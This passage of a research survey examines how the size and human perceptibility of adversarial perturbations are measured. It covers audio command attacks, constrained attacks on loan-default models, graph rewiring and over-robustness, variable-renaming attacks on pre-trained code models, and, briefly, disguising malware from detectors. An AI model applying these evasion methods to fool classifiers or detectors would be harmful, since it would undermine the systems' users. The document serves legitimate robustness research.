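Masking made the noise almost unnoticeable to people who heard a single clip, but those who heard both versions could still pick the original more often than chance.

Neither attack worked in simulated rooms, where echoes distort the sound. Qin and colleagues built louder versions that worked there, and listeners reported noise in 83% of these clips with masking and 100% without it. Listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% in the earlier test. The researchers think the obvious noise in the other clips made the clean ones easier to recognise.

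Several studies had treated noise below −32 decibels as acceptable, meaning that the noise's peak is at most 2.5% of the recording's peak. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested that limit with one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each command, they built noise that would fool a classifier on most recordings of that word, which takes more noise than attacking one recording at a time. Even so, 89% to 99% of the altered recordings met the limit, depending on the command.

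Eighteen people heard the original and altered versions of a recording, then one of the two again, and said which it was. They were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones, where guessing would give 50%. The limit clearly did not keep the noise inaudible in quiet and medium recordings. Listeners may also have detected some of the noise in loud ones, since each figure comes from only 36 answers.

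The limit fails because it compares only the peaks of the noise and the recording. The recording peaks during the spoken word, but the noise continues through the pauses before and after it. Suppose the word peaks at 10,000, the background hiss at 100 and the added noise at 200. The noise measures −34 decibels relative to the word, which is within the limit, but in the pauses its peak is twice that of the hiss.

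Vadillo and Santana recommend measuring the word and the background separately, and using average levels as well as peaks. On their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, one clip scores −35 decibels by the usual measure and −8 by theirs. The University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) describes a later version of the study, which had 36 participants and also found that the usual measures do not match what people hear.

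People could recognise the commands despite the noise. Participants in the 2020 study correctly labelled 102 of 106 altered recordings and 101 of 110 clean ones. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports that listeners correctly labelled 92.0% of recordings altered by another attack on spoken commands and 93.5% of clean ones.

*Dompteur* (2021) describes a defence that makes a speech recogniser process sound more like a person does. Attacks on the recogniser still succeeded, but listening tests confirmed that they had to use noise people could hear.

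A decibel limit has the same weakness as a limit on the percentage of changed words, because both measure the change relative to the whole input, regardless of where the change occurs.

### Tabular data

A loan application in a table is a row of values, such as the amount, the interest rate and the monthly payment. Researchers often scale each value to between 0 and 1 and measure the size of a change by Euclidean distance, as they do for images. But even a small change to a record can make its values inconsistent with each other, a problem that rarely arises with images.

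Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied such contradictions in data from Lending Club, an American loan company. If L is the amount borrowed, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months, the monthly payment I must satisfy

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly payment of $332.14, for a total of about $11,957. If an attack lowers only the payment, to $320, the change is less than 4%, but 36 payments now come to $11,520, which doesn't match the recorded total. Lowering the loan to about $9,634 and correcting the total would make the record possible again, but the attack would then change three values instead of one.

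A *feasibility constraint* is a rule like this that every real record obeys. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relationships between values in the loan data, limits on individual values, and 19 values that an applicant cannot change. They then attacked a neural network that predicts which loans will go unpaid. The table shows the share of 4,000 applications for which each attack succeeded.

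| Attack | Fooled the model | Produced a possible record | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, a standard image attack | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, with records repaired afterwards | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| C-PGD, which penalises broken rules | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |

PGD would seem to fool the model on more than a fifth of the applications if the constraints were ignored, but it never succeeds when they are applied. The model is still unsafe, because MoEvA2 almost always found records that met the constraints and fooled it.

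Simonetto and colleagues also varied the budget from 0.025 to 0.4. C-PGD's success rate levelled off at 0.1, and MoEvA2's improved little beyond 0.2. They chose 0.2 for the main tests, which would let a single value move by a fifth of its full range. A loan officer might well notice a change that large. They describe the budget as a way "to produce imperceptible adversarial examples", but did not show any records to people.

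In the 2023 text survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues write that perturbation size is known to affect both success rate and human perceptibility in other domains. One of the two works they cite for this is the loan study, which supports the claim about success rate but did not measure perceptibility.

The other is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They tested whether training models on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, protected them from realistic ones. They measured the models' accuracy and checked whether altered network traffic met its constraints, such as that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of the traffic altered by PGD met them.

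That study had no human judges either. For text, it used a spelling and grammar checker instead, which filtered out 87.4% of successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The study warns that replacing too many words might destroy a sentence's meaning, but it doesn't measure this. The two works the survey cites therefore don't support its claim that larger changes are easier to notice, although image studies show that the claim is true of at least one other domain.

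More recent work still defines size without human judgement. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest Euclidean change that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. The 2022 study mentions an exception by Cartella and colleagues, whose measure for credit-card fraud accounts for each value's importance and whether people check it. Such a measure is closer to what an attacker needs, since an analyst won't notice a change to a value they never look at.

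An impossible record resembles an ungrammatical sentence, except that simple arithmetic can prove the record wrong, whereas readers may disagree about the sentence.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network can classify a node from its features and those of its neighbours, for example to predict a paper's topic. The size of an attack is normally the number of links it adds or removes, and the limit on that number may apply to each node or to the whole graph.

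People can't easily inspect a large graph, so they can't say whether a node still belongs to its original class. Some researchers instead require an attack to preserve a general property of the graph, such as how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) shows that an attack can meet this requirement and still rewire the whole graph. If A is linked to B and C to D, an attacker can replace those links with A to D and C to B. Every node keeps the same number of links, and the attacker can repeat the swap across the graph.

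Gosch and colleagues used a calculation instead of human judgment to decide whether an attack had changed a node's true class. They generated artificial graphs with two classes, in which nodes of the same class are more likely to be linked. Because they knew the rules that produced each graph, they could work out which class was more likely for any node before and after an attack. They counted the true class as changed when the other class became more likely.

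A simplified version shows why nodes with few links are vulnerable. If the two classes are equally large, the evidence for a node's original class is

F + w(a − b),

where F is the evidence from the node's own features, a the number of neighbours in the original class, b the number in the other class, and w a positive weight. The original class is the more likely one while this total is above zero. Each link removed from a neighbour in the original class lowers a − b by one, and so does each link added to a node in the other class.

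Suppose an attacker has a budget of four link changes, and the target node's features favour neither class, so F is zero. If the node has two links, both within its class, the attacker can remove them and add two to the other class. The difference a − b falls from 2 to −2, and the true class changes. If the node has 18 links within its class and two outside it, the same budget lowers the difference only from 16 to 12.

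Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes in artificial graphs, a large share of the changes allowed by the usual budgets altered the node's true class. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so the usual budgets often allow such changes there too.

Gosch and colleagues found that every graph neural network they examined sometimes kept predicting the old class after the true class had changed, which they call *over-robustness*. Ordinary tests count this as a success because they are based on the assumption that any attack within the budget leaves the true class unchanged. A considerable part of the robustness those tests measured on the artificial graphs was over-robustness. Adding a step that spreads the known labels along the links reduced the problem without making the models less accurate or easier to attack.

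The calculation is exact only for artificial graphs, although Gosch and colleagues saw similar patterns in real ones. It also measures what the links suggest about a node, which may differ from what the node is. If someone deletes a biology paper's citations and adds links to physics papers, its links may suggest physics, but the paper is still about biology. Whether its true class has changed depends on whether the label describes the paper's content or its place in the network.

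Similarly, replacing two words may erase the original opinion in a three-word review but would barely change a long review.

### Code

Programs can change a great deal and still do the same thing. AIMED, one of the attacks in a 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, disguises malicious Windows programs and runs each altered version in an isolated test environment to check that it still works. Measured by the features the detector uses, the working altered versions were on average 42 times as far from the original programs as the nearest harmless programs were. A few extreme programs may account for much of that average.

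Source code also has human readers. An attack on a model that analyses code can rename variables, and the natural measure of perturbation size is then the number of variables renamed. If the attack renames a variable everywhere it appears and avoids names already in use, the program behaves exactly as before, so the attack can only make the code look less natural.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) presents ALERT, an attack that renames variables to suit the surrounding code. Changing "index" to "position" would attract little attention, but changing it to "qx7" might puzzle a reader. The study compares ALERT with MHM, an earlier attack that does not account for naturalness, and with a version of MHM that chooses from ALERT's pool of names.

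Four people with computer-science degrees and at least four years of programming experience compared the original and altered versions of 100 code snippets. They consistently found ALERT's versions natural and MHM's unnatural. ALERT and MHM also search differently and may have renamed different numbers of variables, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the names chosen. The modified MHM is a better control because it keeps the original search and changes only the names available. The study concludes that ALERT's names make altered code much more natural, but four raters are too few to show how widely other programmers would agree.

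*Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024) made four increasingly unnatural versions of each program to test automatic measures of naturalness. It used changes that preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables to "VAR_" plus a number or inserting irrelevant code. The same versions would suit an experiment in which programmers judge how suspicious each one looks.

Renaming a variable is like replacing a word with a perfect synonym, which cannot change the meaning but can still sound wrong.
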